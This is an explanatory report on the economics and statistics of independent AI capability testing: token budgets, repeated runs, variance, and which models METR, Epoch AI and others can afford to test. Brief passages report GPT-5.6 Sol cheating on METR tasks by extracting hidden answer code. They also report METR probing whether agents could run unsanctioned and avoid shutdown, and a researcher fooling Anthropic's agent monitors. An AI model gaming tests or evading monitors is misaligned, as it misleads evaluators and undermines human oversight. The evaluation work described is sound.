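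The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is strong for cyber tasks and mixed elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model's success rate rose per tenfold increase in tokens, counting from the point where it began to solve tasks. The rank correlation between this slope and the model's release date was 0.94 on cyber tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on the other two benchmarks. The cyber correlation is based on ten models, and each of the others on only six.

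A tester with a fixed budget can also solve fewer tasks by splitting it across too many runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added less than three percentage points, and only when the total budget was close to the largest tested. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

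Readers often can't tell whether a cap has lowered a published score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks. Of those, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no spending limit.

### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Irregular suggests judging the economics of a task by its cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most runs to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where cost per success is lowest to avoid overspending.

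That works well for someone who wants tasks done cheaply, but it could mislead a tester looking for dangerous abilities. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At $1.20 per million tokens, if every run used its full budget, a success would cost $48 with the smaller budget and $200 with the larger. A tester using the smaller budget would miss five out of every six successes, and a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay $200 for one.

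### Is an hour of agent work getting dearer?

A tester that raises its spending caps as models improve needs to know how fast the bill will grow. Longer tasks cost more in total, but people disagree about whether agents are also becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they replace.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argued in December 2025 that they probably are. He divides the cost of using a model on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. His data come from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the amount it may spend per task. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes goes far past that point.

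Ord marked a "sweet spot" on each model's curve, where the cost per hour is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Costs at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 per hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At both marked points, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence of an exponential rise.

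He also pointed out serious weaknesses. METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI reasoning models from the price of the older o1, so the models' true costs could be several times lower, and the upward trend depends heavily on them. He later said in a discussion that his subset of METR's data was enough only to raise the question.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it looked at completed tasks that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. It estimated the cost of each successful run from its token count and divided that by the cost of paying a human to do the same task. The median ratio was about 3% for current leading models, and the ratio showed no upward trend from one model to the next. Capping spending at one thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed progress, and the horizon still doubled about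 every three months.

The critic mainly objects to Ord dividing the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. METR calculates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of every length, so successes on four-hour tasks can lengthen a horizon that ends up below two hours. The budget has to be large enough for those four-hour tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to give it a horizon in that range. The critic estimates that, across the models, the method overstates the hourly cost of a typical success by 9 to 64 times.

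This objection seems right. A budget is a ceiling, and most successful runs cost much less. An error that varies so much between models could also make a trend appear where none exists. But the 3% figure is also biased, because the long tasks that a model completes are probably the cheaper ones. The critic accepts this but argues that it affects the level of the ratio more than the trend. Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis.

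Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best available at their release, so his analysis leaves out how quickly a given ability later becomes cheaper. Testers of new flagship models still gain little from that fall in cost.

### What the dispute means for a tester's bill

A tester also pays for failed runs, and half of all runs fail on tasks at a model's 50% horizon. If each successful GPT-5 run cost $1.29 and each failed run used up a $10 budget, the average run would cost about $5.65. The tester would then spend $11.29 per success, nearly nine times the critic's figure.

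Many failed runs end sooner than that. When the critic included failures, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models. Bai and colleagues found similar differences when they compared 100 tasks that all eight of their models failed with 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi-K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, used about 2 million. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. A tester therefore can't assume that a model with low token prices will be cheap to test on tasks it mostly fails.

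Testing will cost more as tasks get longer, even if the critic is right. At 3% of a $120 hourly wage, a successful run costs $7.20 on a two-hour task and about $58 on a 16-hour task. Ten 16-hour tasks with six runs each would cost about $3,500 if failed runs cost no more than successful ones, or about $15,000 if failed runs added as much as they did in the GPT-5 example. The same 60 runs would cost $115,200 at the $120 per hour that Ord calculated for GPT-5 near its limit.

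## How many repeated runs does a reliable result need?

Because a model's results vary from one attempt to the next, a single run may give a misleading score. The number of runs a tester needs depends on the question. One run per task can reveal a large gap between two models, but confirming a gap of one percentage point can take dozens.

### Why the same model passes and then fails

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Each token affects the choice of later ones, so a small difference early in a run can change everything that follows.

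*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, tried to fix the same piece of web software. The first 93 tokens were identical. After that, the wording differed slightly and the runs used different first commands. One run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

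This happened even with the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, set to zero. At that setting the model should always pick the most likely token, but tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change the choice.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per setup, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst scores with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores steadier, so it can't replace repeated runs, and it cut one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

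Factors outside the agent also make results vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or overloaded web services, timeout and retry rules, and inexact grading.

### Two sources of error

A mean score can be wrong because the tester happened to choose easy or hard tasks, or because the model was lucky or unlucky in its runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With T tasks and k runs at each, the variance of the mean score is:

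> (between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ k) ÷ T

The between-task variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much results differ between runs of the same task. If the model solves a task with probability p, the within-task variance for that task is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the model always passes or always fails. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

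METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Suppose there are 100 such tasks and GPT-5 has a 50% chance of solving each of the uncertain ones. Its mean score is 50%, the between-task variance is 0.167, and the within-task variance is 0.083. With one run per task, the two variances add up to 0.25, so the variance of the mean is 0.25 ÷ 100, or 0.0025, and the standard error is 5.0 percentage points.

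The table shows what more runs would achieve and what they would cost at an assumed $7 per run, as in the earlier 50-step example on Claude Fable 5.2 with caching.

| Runs per task | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind | Standard error for the same 100 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | $700 |
| 2 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | $1,400 |
| 6 | 4.2 points | 1.2 points | $4,200 |
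| 16 | 4.1 points | 0.7 points | $11,200 |

Repeated runs barely help a tester who wants to know how GPT-5 would do on new tasks, because they can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks. They help much more when the tester only wants to know how it does on these 100 tasks.

The 50% assumption looks reasonable. It implies that differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance in single-run results. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 64 times on each question in GAIA and found that these differences accounted for 63% to 77% of the variance, depending on difficulty. For the older GPT-4o on the hardest questions, they accounted for only 30%, so most of the variance came from luck.

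### More tasks or more repeats?

For measuring general ability, adding new tasks is far more efficient than repeating the same ones. In the example, 139 tasks run once each would give the same standard error as 100 tasks run six times each, which takes 600 runs.

However, new tasks also need human completion times. Paying people $100 an hour to make three two-hour attempts at each of the 39 extra tasks would cost $23,400. The 461 runs saved are worth about $3,200 per model, so the savings would not cover that cost until the eighth model, even without including the cost of writing the tasks.

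The choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty in METR's time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction, according to a METR note from March 2026. Repeating runs on the same tasks would do little to reduce this uncertainty. When METR left out the 34 tasks with public solutions, from a suite of about 230, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about seven, mostly because of a handful of tasks. The suite also contains only about 80 families of similar tasks, and similar tasks add less information than unrelated ones.

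Repeats are much more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks. If both models vary as much as GPT-5 does in the example, the difference between their scores on those 100 tasks has to exceed about 8.0 points to be statistically significant with one run per task, but only about 3.3 points with six runs.

A tester who wants to say which model is better at such tasks in general still has to account for which tasks were chosen. That choice matters less when comparing models than when scoring one model, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

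*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) similarly found in real results that, when two models answered the same questions, random variation in their answers usually caused more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing typical models problem by problem lowered the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to 8. Averaging repeated answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

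Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, so the cost rises quickly as differences shrink. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The costs below use the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run.

| Improvement to detect | Passes per agent | Cost per agent |
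|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | $920 |
| 5 points | 2 | $1,840 |
| 2 points | 9 | $8,280 |
| 1 point | 36 | $33,120 |

These figures come from three open models, so a current flagship model might need more or fewer runs. They cover only run-to-run error on the same 500 tasks.

Some tests consist of one long task, so testers can't average scores across tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for comparing setups on a single task. If real differences between setups account for half the variance in single-run scores, averaging four runs per setup raises that share to 80%, a common standard for reliability. If they account for only a tenth, reaching 80% takes 36 runs per setup.

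Adding tasks or repeated runs helps little when the scaffold is the main source of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) scored the reliability of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's model rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means the order would hold with other tasks and scaffolds. The nine benchmarks scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised any of these scores by at most 0.10, because the leaderboard had tried only two or three scaffolds on each benchmark.

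Hardy and colleagues recommend using a few tasks from each of several benchmarks to rank models across many kinds of work. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. But the leaderboard has few repeated runs, so their analysis can't fully separate luck from real differences in how each model and scaffold handles a task.

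### How many runs testers make

METR lists six runs per task on its main page, but wrote in its March note that models typically make eight attempts, with some variation. In the GPT-5 example, six runs remove most of the error that repeated runs can remove, so stopping at six seems sensible.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems, and eight times on MATH Level 5, an easier mathematics test. These tests are cheap enough to repeat. The repeats are less useful for estimating general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, and the error would have been about 3.5 points with a single run.

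The UK AI Security Institute ran each of its 71 cyber tasks five times, and Artificial Analysis runs its software project tasks three times. Hugging Face estimates that running each task eight times instead of once would have raised the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from about $40,000 to about $320,000.

### Succeeding every time

The average success rate is the share of all runs that succeed. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know how consistently it succeeds at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k tries at a task.

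Early results from testing agents showed that a single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. Hugging Face reports that one agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on fewer than 2% of them. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

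In the GPT-5 example, the average over six runs is 50%, but the model would succeed every time on 34% of tasks and at least once on 66%. Testers can't calculate either of the last two figures from one run per task. A company that wants to automate refunds should look at the 34%. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should pay more attention to the 66%, because an attacker can often try again.

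Bjarnason and colleagues measured a similar spread in DeepSWE-preview, a coding model. It solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five.

An average can also hide changes on individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, and compares settings task by task. This lets a tester see whether a change helped the agent on some tasks but made it less reliable on others.

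Newer models have improved less in consistency than in average success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times per task on GAIA and on 26 checked τ-bench tasks. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Overall reliability, which also includes how well a model handles changed conditions and predicts its own failures, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the current flagships.

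Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency score for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the model always fails therefore gets the same perfect score as one it always solves. This may partly explain why smaller models often looked as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Five runs are also few for estimating this score. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score zero, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average.

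To measure reliability, Rabanser and colleagues also tried five rewordings of each task, simulated technical faults and changed the format of the tools, so each model needed at least a dozen attempts per task.

### What repeats cost in coverage

With a fixed budget, running each model more times means testing fewer models. At Kapoor and Stroebl's average cost, running each task eight times would raise the bill for one model from about $4,400 to about $35,600. The $40,000 that covered nine models would then cover only one. The leaderboard's team has since paused adding new models in order to work on reliability.

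A tester who can afford 600 task runs could run one model six times on each of the 100 tasks in the GPT-5 example, three models twice or six models once. With two runs per task, two models' scores would have to differ by more than about 5.7 points for the difference to be significant, compared with 8.0 points with one run. A reasonable approach would be to start with one or two runs for every model and pay for more only where the scores are close.

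Repeat runs on flagship models leave the least money for testing other models. One extra run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5.2 costs as much as first runs on well over 100 models as cheap to test as Muse Ember.

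## Which models do independent testers choose, and what reasons do they give?

Testers that run long agent tasks mostly choose new flagship models, while those that run short, cheap tests also cover small and old models. Groups with little money often can't afford to test flagship models.

### METR

METR tries to evaluate notable releases, but warns that "comprehensive coverage is not something we can promise" because its capacity is limited. It tends to prioritize models when people will use the results to assess risks from AI acting on its own. It also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

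METR keeps a log of the models it adds to its time-horizon page. As of early September 2026, the log ran from March 2025 to May 2026:

| Developer | Models added, March to December 2025 | Models added, January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 |
| Google | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | at least 2 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |
| Total | at least 15 | 7 |

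These counts are slightly low because METR also measured a few models that aren't in the log, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic made 14 of the 22 or so models, and Meta made none.

Small models are almost as rare. The log has only two clear cases of a developer's smaller model: OpenAI's o4-mini, which METR added on the same day as the larger o3, and gpt-oss-120b, which it added on the same day as GPT-5. The log has no entries for the cheap Haiku models from Anthropic or Flash models from Google.

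METR's coverage also narrowed in 2026. At least six of the models it added in 2025 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them: two from DeepSeek, at least two Qwen models, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. All seven models it added in 2026 were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

METR doesn't explain that change, but its priorities could account for it. If it wants to find out early whether any model can do dangerous things without human help, the strongest models matter most. Open-weight models also take extra work to set up. METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because METR's tasks are private, keeps no record of inputs or outputs.

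### The flagships METR skipped

METR also misses some flagship models. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. The list was incomplete, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were missing from both it and the log, although Artificial Analysis had tested both models by June.

Grok 4.3 is the most serious of the three named gaps, because METR had added nothing from xAI since Grok 4 in July 2025. The other two gaps are smaller because METR has some information about the models before and after them. It measured GPT-5.4 and later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which fall on either side of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 similarly falls between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5.

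METR added some models to its time horizon results months after their release. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and METR added it in June 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and METR added it in February 2026, though METR's move to a larger task suite may have caused that delay. METR added o3 and o4-mini on the day OpenAI released them, which is possible only with access before release.

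### Testing a flagship on fewer tasks

After May 2026, METR kept testing flagships but often used far fewer tasks than the 228 in the full time-horizon suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the test didn't produce one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

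In its next evaluation, METR (2026) started the full suite on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. More runs wouldn't have removed this uncertainty, which was about what should count as a success. The model still had no entry in METR's log in September.

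METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. A full time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so that schedule would have left little room for restarts. METR was also asking the narrower question of whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One of the five tasks was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

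The same task was central to the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on the speedrun result and Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

Readers therefore need to check what METR did when it "evaluated" a model. It may have done about 1,000 runs on a standard suite, which allow comparison with earlier models, or it may have used a handful of tasks and some information from the developer. It may also have tested an early version of the model, as it did for the last time horizon in the log, that of Claude Mythos Preview.

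METR had good reason to stop relying on the old suite, because its measurements had reached 16 hours and it considers longer ones unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's chart as growing model by model until it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend the method past the longest current tasks, which take people up to 30 hours.

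METR published a replacement in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models that bear on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Scoring a task like this takes researchers' time for every model added, which favours testing few models.

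METR's other work is even more concentrated. Besides testing models, it reviews developers' own risk reports and tries to break their internal monitoring systems, which it can do only if the developer cooperates. Its list of updates for January to early November 2026 includes a total of eight model evaluations, reviews and break-in exercises of this kind, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI.

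### Epoch AI

Epoch AI uses broader criteria. Its top priority is to track the best AI performance, so it puts leading releases from the main developers first. It also includes the best downloadable models, models from outside the United States, and models whose training computation it can estimate, so that it can study how performance varies with openness, country and training computation. By these criteria, a strong downloadable model from China is worth testing even if it is well behind the leading models.

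Epoch AI tests only the versions of models that developers have trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. From the benchmarks it runs itself, it also excludes models that a developer has used only internally, such as Google's older PaLM.

Cost affects Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks more visibly than its choice of models. It prefers to take results from outside when a benchmark is realistic, rigorous, widely used and "prohibitively expensive for us to run internally". The effect shows in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the index, from three kinds of source:

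| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | METR's time horizons, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Remote Labor Index |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, Cybench |

Most of the long agent tests are in the outside group, including those in which agents operate a desktop computer (OSWorld), work at a command line (Terminal-Bench) or attempt freelance projects (Remote Labor Index). But cost can't explain every entry, because the group also includes cheap question-and-answer tests such as SimpleBench.

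Epoch AI does run one expensive test, its own MirrorCode. A single billion-token attempt would cost about $1,300 on Claude Fable 5.2, roughly as much as all 16 passes through GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI seems willing to pay this much for a test that nobody else runs, and to rely on other groups where they already publish results.

This saves money, but it means that Epoch AI's data has the same gaps as other testers' data. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it has no time horizon for a model that METR skips. The 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores aren't independent tests. This hardly matters now for most of them, which are old general-knowledge or reasoning tests, but it matters more for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

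Cheap tests let Epoch AI cover many more models. It ran Yi-34B-Chat, an older open-weight model, 16 times on GPQA Diamond even though the model scored only 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also scored 15%. Both scored so low because they often failed to answer in the required format. At 10,000 tokens per answer, 16 passes with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $16, so there is little reason to leave a small model out.

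The index scores 264 models but requires only four benchmark results for each. GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SimpleQA Verified (a test of short factual questions) would be enough. A small model can therefore have a score on the same scale as the flagship models even if no one has tested it as an agent.

The index also uses a model's best score on each benchmark across all the settings testers have tried, including different levels of reasoning effort. This is sensible for measuring the most a model can do, but it favours the models testers care about most, since a model that nobody has tried at its highest effort setting may score lower than it could.

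Epoch AI tests far fewer models when the tasks are more realistic. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Artificial Analysis

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard first tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, it had grown from 21,730 runs to 26,597 by April 2026. The extra runs would be about enough to test two more models on all nine benchmarks, and would have cost about $9,000 at the earlier average cost per run.

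The team then paused testing of new models to work on reliability, because it had found serious problems with its existing results. A tenth or eleventh model would have added more scores with the same faults. One scaffold for τ-bench had leaked test data, and the team removed it in December 2025. An agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. On two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs.

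Despite the pause, the group tested new models elsewhere. Its later reliability study used only two benchmarks so that it could pay for testing more models, 15 in all, and for more repeated runs.

Artificial Analysis went furthest toward testing many models for little money each. By 2025, it had spent about $7,600 testing more than 90 models, or around $83 each, compared with about $4,400 for each of the nine models on the leaderboard. It could cover so many because its benchmarks at the time were mostly short questions and most of the models answered without reasoning tokens.

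Since then, it has added long agent tasks to its index, which made flagships much more expensive to test. It still covers cheap models such as Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5, which add little to its testing costs.

### Groups that can't afford the flagships

METR has much more money than most university groups. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It leaves out small models mainly because they matter less to the risks it studies. A group with a few thousand dollars can easily test small models but may have to leave out the most expensive ones.

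Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits when testing leading agents. One run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three attempts each would cost about $171,000, at Hugging Face's estimate of $9,500 per attempt. The same comparison on MLE-bench would cost about $100,000.

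The prices make this argument plausible for universities and journalists. It is weaker for government institutes, at least in the UK, where the AI Security Institute has paid for runs of up to 100 million tokens. Hugging Face's article gives prices but no examples of groups that dropped a particular model, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

Benchmark designers expect tight budgets. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench. ResearchGym, in which agents attempt research problems from published machine-learning papers, limits each attempt to $10 of API use and 12 to 24 hours on one modest graphics processor. Hugging Face estimates that three attempts at each of ResearchGym's five test tasks cost $540 to $1,260 per agent, so comparing six models would cost about $3,200 to $7,600.

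A dollar limit lets a testing group with little money include a flagship model, but puts that model at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 4,000 tokens at each step, $10 would pay for 68 steps on Claude Fable 5.2, even with ideal caching. A cheaper model could take many more steps for the same money. The test fairly measures what each model can do for $10, but it may understate what the expensive model could do with a larger budget.

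Groups can also switch to open-weight models. Bjarnason and colleagues used 60,000 runs to study randomness in coding agents. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price per run, these would have cost about $110,000, but the team used three open models instead. They may also have chosen open models because researchers can control the settings more closely and rerun exactly the same version later. Because of this choice, some of the most careful evidence on how much agents' scores vary comes from models that were well behind the flagships.

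## Is money the main limit, or are staff, time and access?

Testers who are short of money should favour cheap models, because one test on a flagship costs as much as the same test on dozens of small models. Yet METR's time-horizon log consists mostly of flagships. METR's interest in the strongest models explains part of this. The rest depends on which resource a tester runs out of first, because a tester short of staff gains little by choosing a cheap model.

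### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a tester has $40,000 to spend on tokens. A flagship model costs $10,000 to test and a small model costs $500. Each model also takes one person two weeks to test.

If the tester has plenty of staff, its budget covers four flagships or 80 small models. It should therefore test flagships only if it values one flagship result more than 20 small-model results.

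If the tester has only eight weeks of staff time, it can test four models of any kind. Four flagships would use the whole $40,000. Four small models would cost $2,000, leaving $38,000 that the staff would have no time to use. Each flagship now displaces only one small model, so the tester should choose flagships even if it values them only slightly more.

The table shows the best choice for a tester that values one flagship result as much as five small-model results.

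| Staff time available | Best choice | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 4 flagships | $40,000 |
| 20 weeks | 3 flagships and 7 small models | $33,500 |
| 40 weeks | 3 flagships and 17 small models | $38,500 |
| 160 weeks | 80 small models | $40,000 |

Making the work faster has much the same effect as hiring. If each model took one working day instead of two weeks, a tester with eight weeks of staff time would do best to test two flagships and 38 small models. Faster testing may be how Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis cover so many small models, since question-and-answer tests need much less staff attention than agent tests.

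A tight budget that also has to cover wages can still push a tester towards flagships. If two weeks of work on each model cost $8,000, testing a flagship costs $18,000 in total and testing a small model costs $8,500. A budget of $40,000 then pays for two flagships or four small models. The flagship is about twice as expensive to test, compared with 20 times when only tokens are counted. If the developer provides the tokens for free, both cost the same to test.

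### Where the weeks go at METR

METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should in theory take about a day. But the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Much of the difference is staff work on setup, restarts and the review for cheating. Unreleased models need extra setup because staff must arrange access controls and work out why a new API behaves as it does. After the runs, staff also check whether the model had enough tokens. A model's low price doesn't shorten any of this work.

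The review for cheating can be decisive, as it was when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. For a reliable result, METR would have needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, and people to write them.

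Tokens are a small expense by comparison. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 1,000 runs like the earlier 50-step example would cost about $7,000 with caching, and METR gets many of its tokens free. A small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost even less. METR's log contains only two clear cases of small models, but it should contain many if token costs were METR's main problem.

That alone doesn't prove a shortage of staff, because METR may not care much about small models. But METR also skipped the flagships Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which is better evidence because they were all on public sale and METR didn't need special permission to test them. METR attributes such gaps to "limited capacity".

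METR's pace fits that explanation. The log covers about 61 weeks, from March 2025 to May 2026, and lists roughly 22 models. A single team working continuously at two weeks per model would have finished about 30. The comparison is rough because METR can test several models at once and some evaluations take longer than two weeks.

### What else METR's staff were doing

METR's staff also had larger projects to finish. The log gained only three models from March to June, the period covered by METR's *Progress Report* (2026). During those months METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start running without permission and avoid being shut down.

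For that report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. One researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

This work gave METR information that a time horizon can't provide, and it covered Meta, which has no models in the log. It probably also left METR less time for routine measurements. That may well have been the right choice, but readers who judge METR's coverage by the log alone will miss some of what it examined.

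METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, so another possible explanation for the skipped flagships is that METR tried GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 and found the result too unreliable to publish.

That would still depend on staff, because people have to build the harder tasks. METR's November update, which introduced new ones, lists 11 contributors (Kinniment and colleagues). That is equal to nearly a third of the 35 staff METR had in August, though the contributors may not have worked on it full-time.

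### Why METR can't simply hire more people

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, has twice identified staff as the main constraint. In a fundraising post, she wrote that METR needed more researchers and engineers to publish more and better work. It was competing for them with AI companies, whose pay was rising so fast that the amount METR could raise partly limited its hiring. Extra money would therefore have helped METR, mainly by paying salaries.

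By August 2026 Barnes thought METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough suitable people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, says that METR was offering up to $503,000 a year and that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. The fundraising post is probably older, because in it Barnes was open to donations from AI companies' employees, which METR no longer accepted by August.

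One salary at the top of that range, $503,000 a year, would pay for about 70 flagship evaluations at $7,000 each. In the invented example, two weeks of work at that salary would cost about $19,300, bringing the total to $29,300 for testing a flagship and $19,800 for a small model. Choosing the small model would then save only about a third.

High pay may not be enough to attract people. Chris Painter, METR's president, says its salaries are close to those at AI companies but it can't offer shares. That gap has probably mattered more since Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Newsroom America mentions in its report on METR's November update. Painter thinks more AI company employees might join if governments set up a clear regulatory system.

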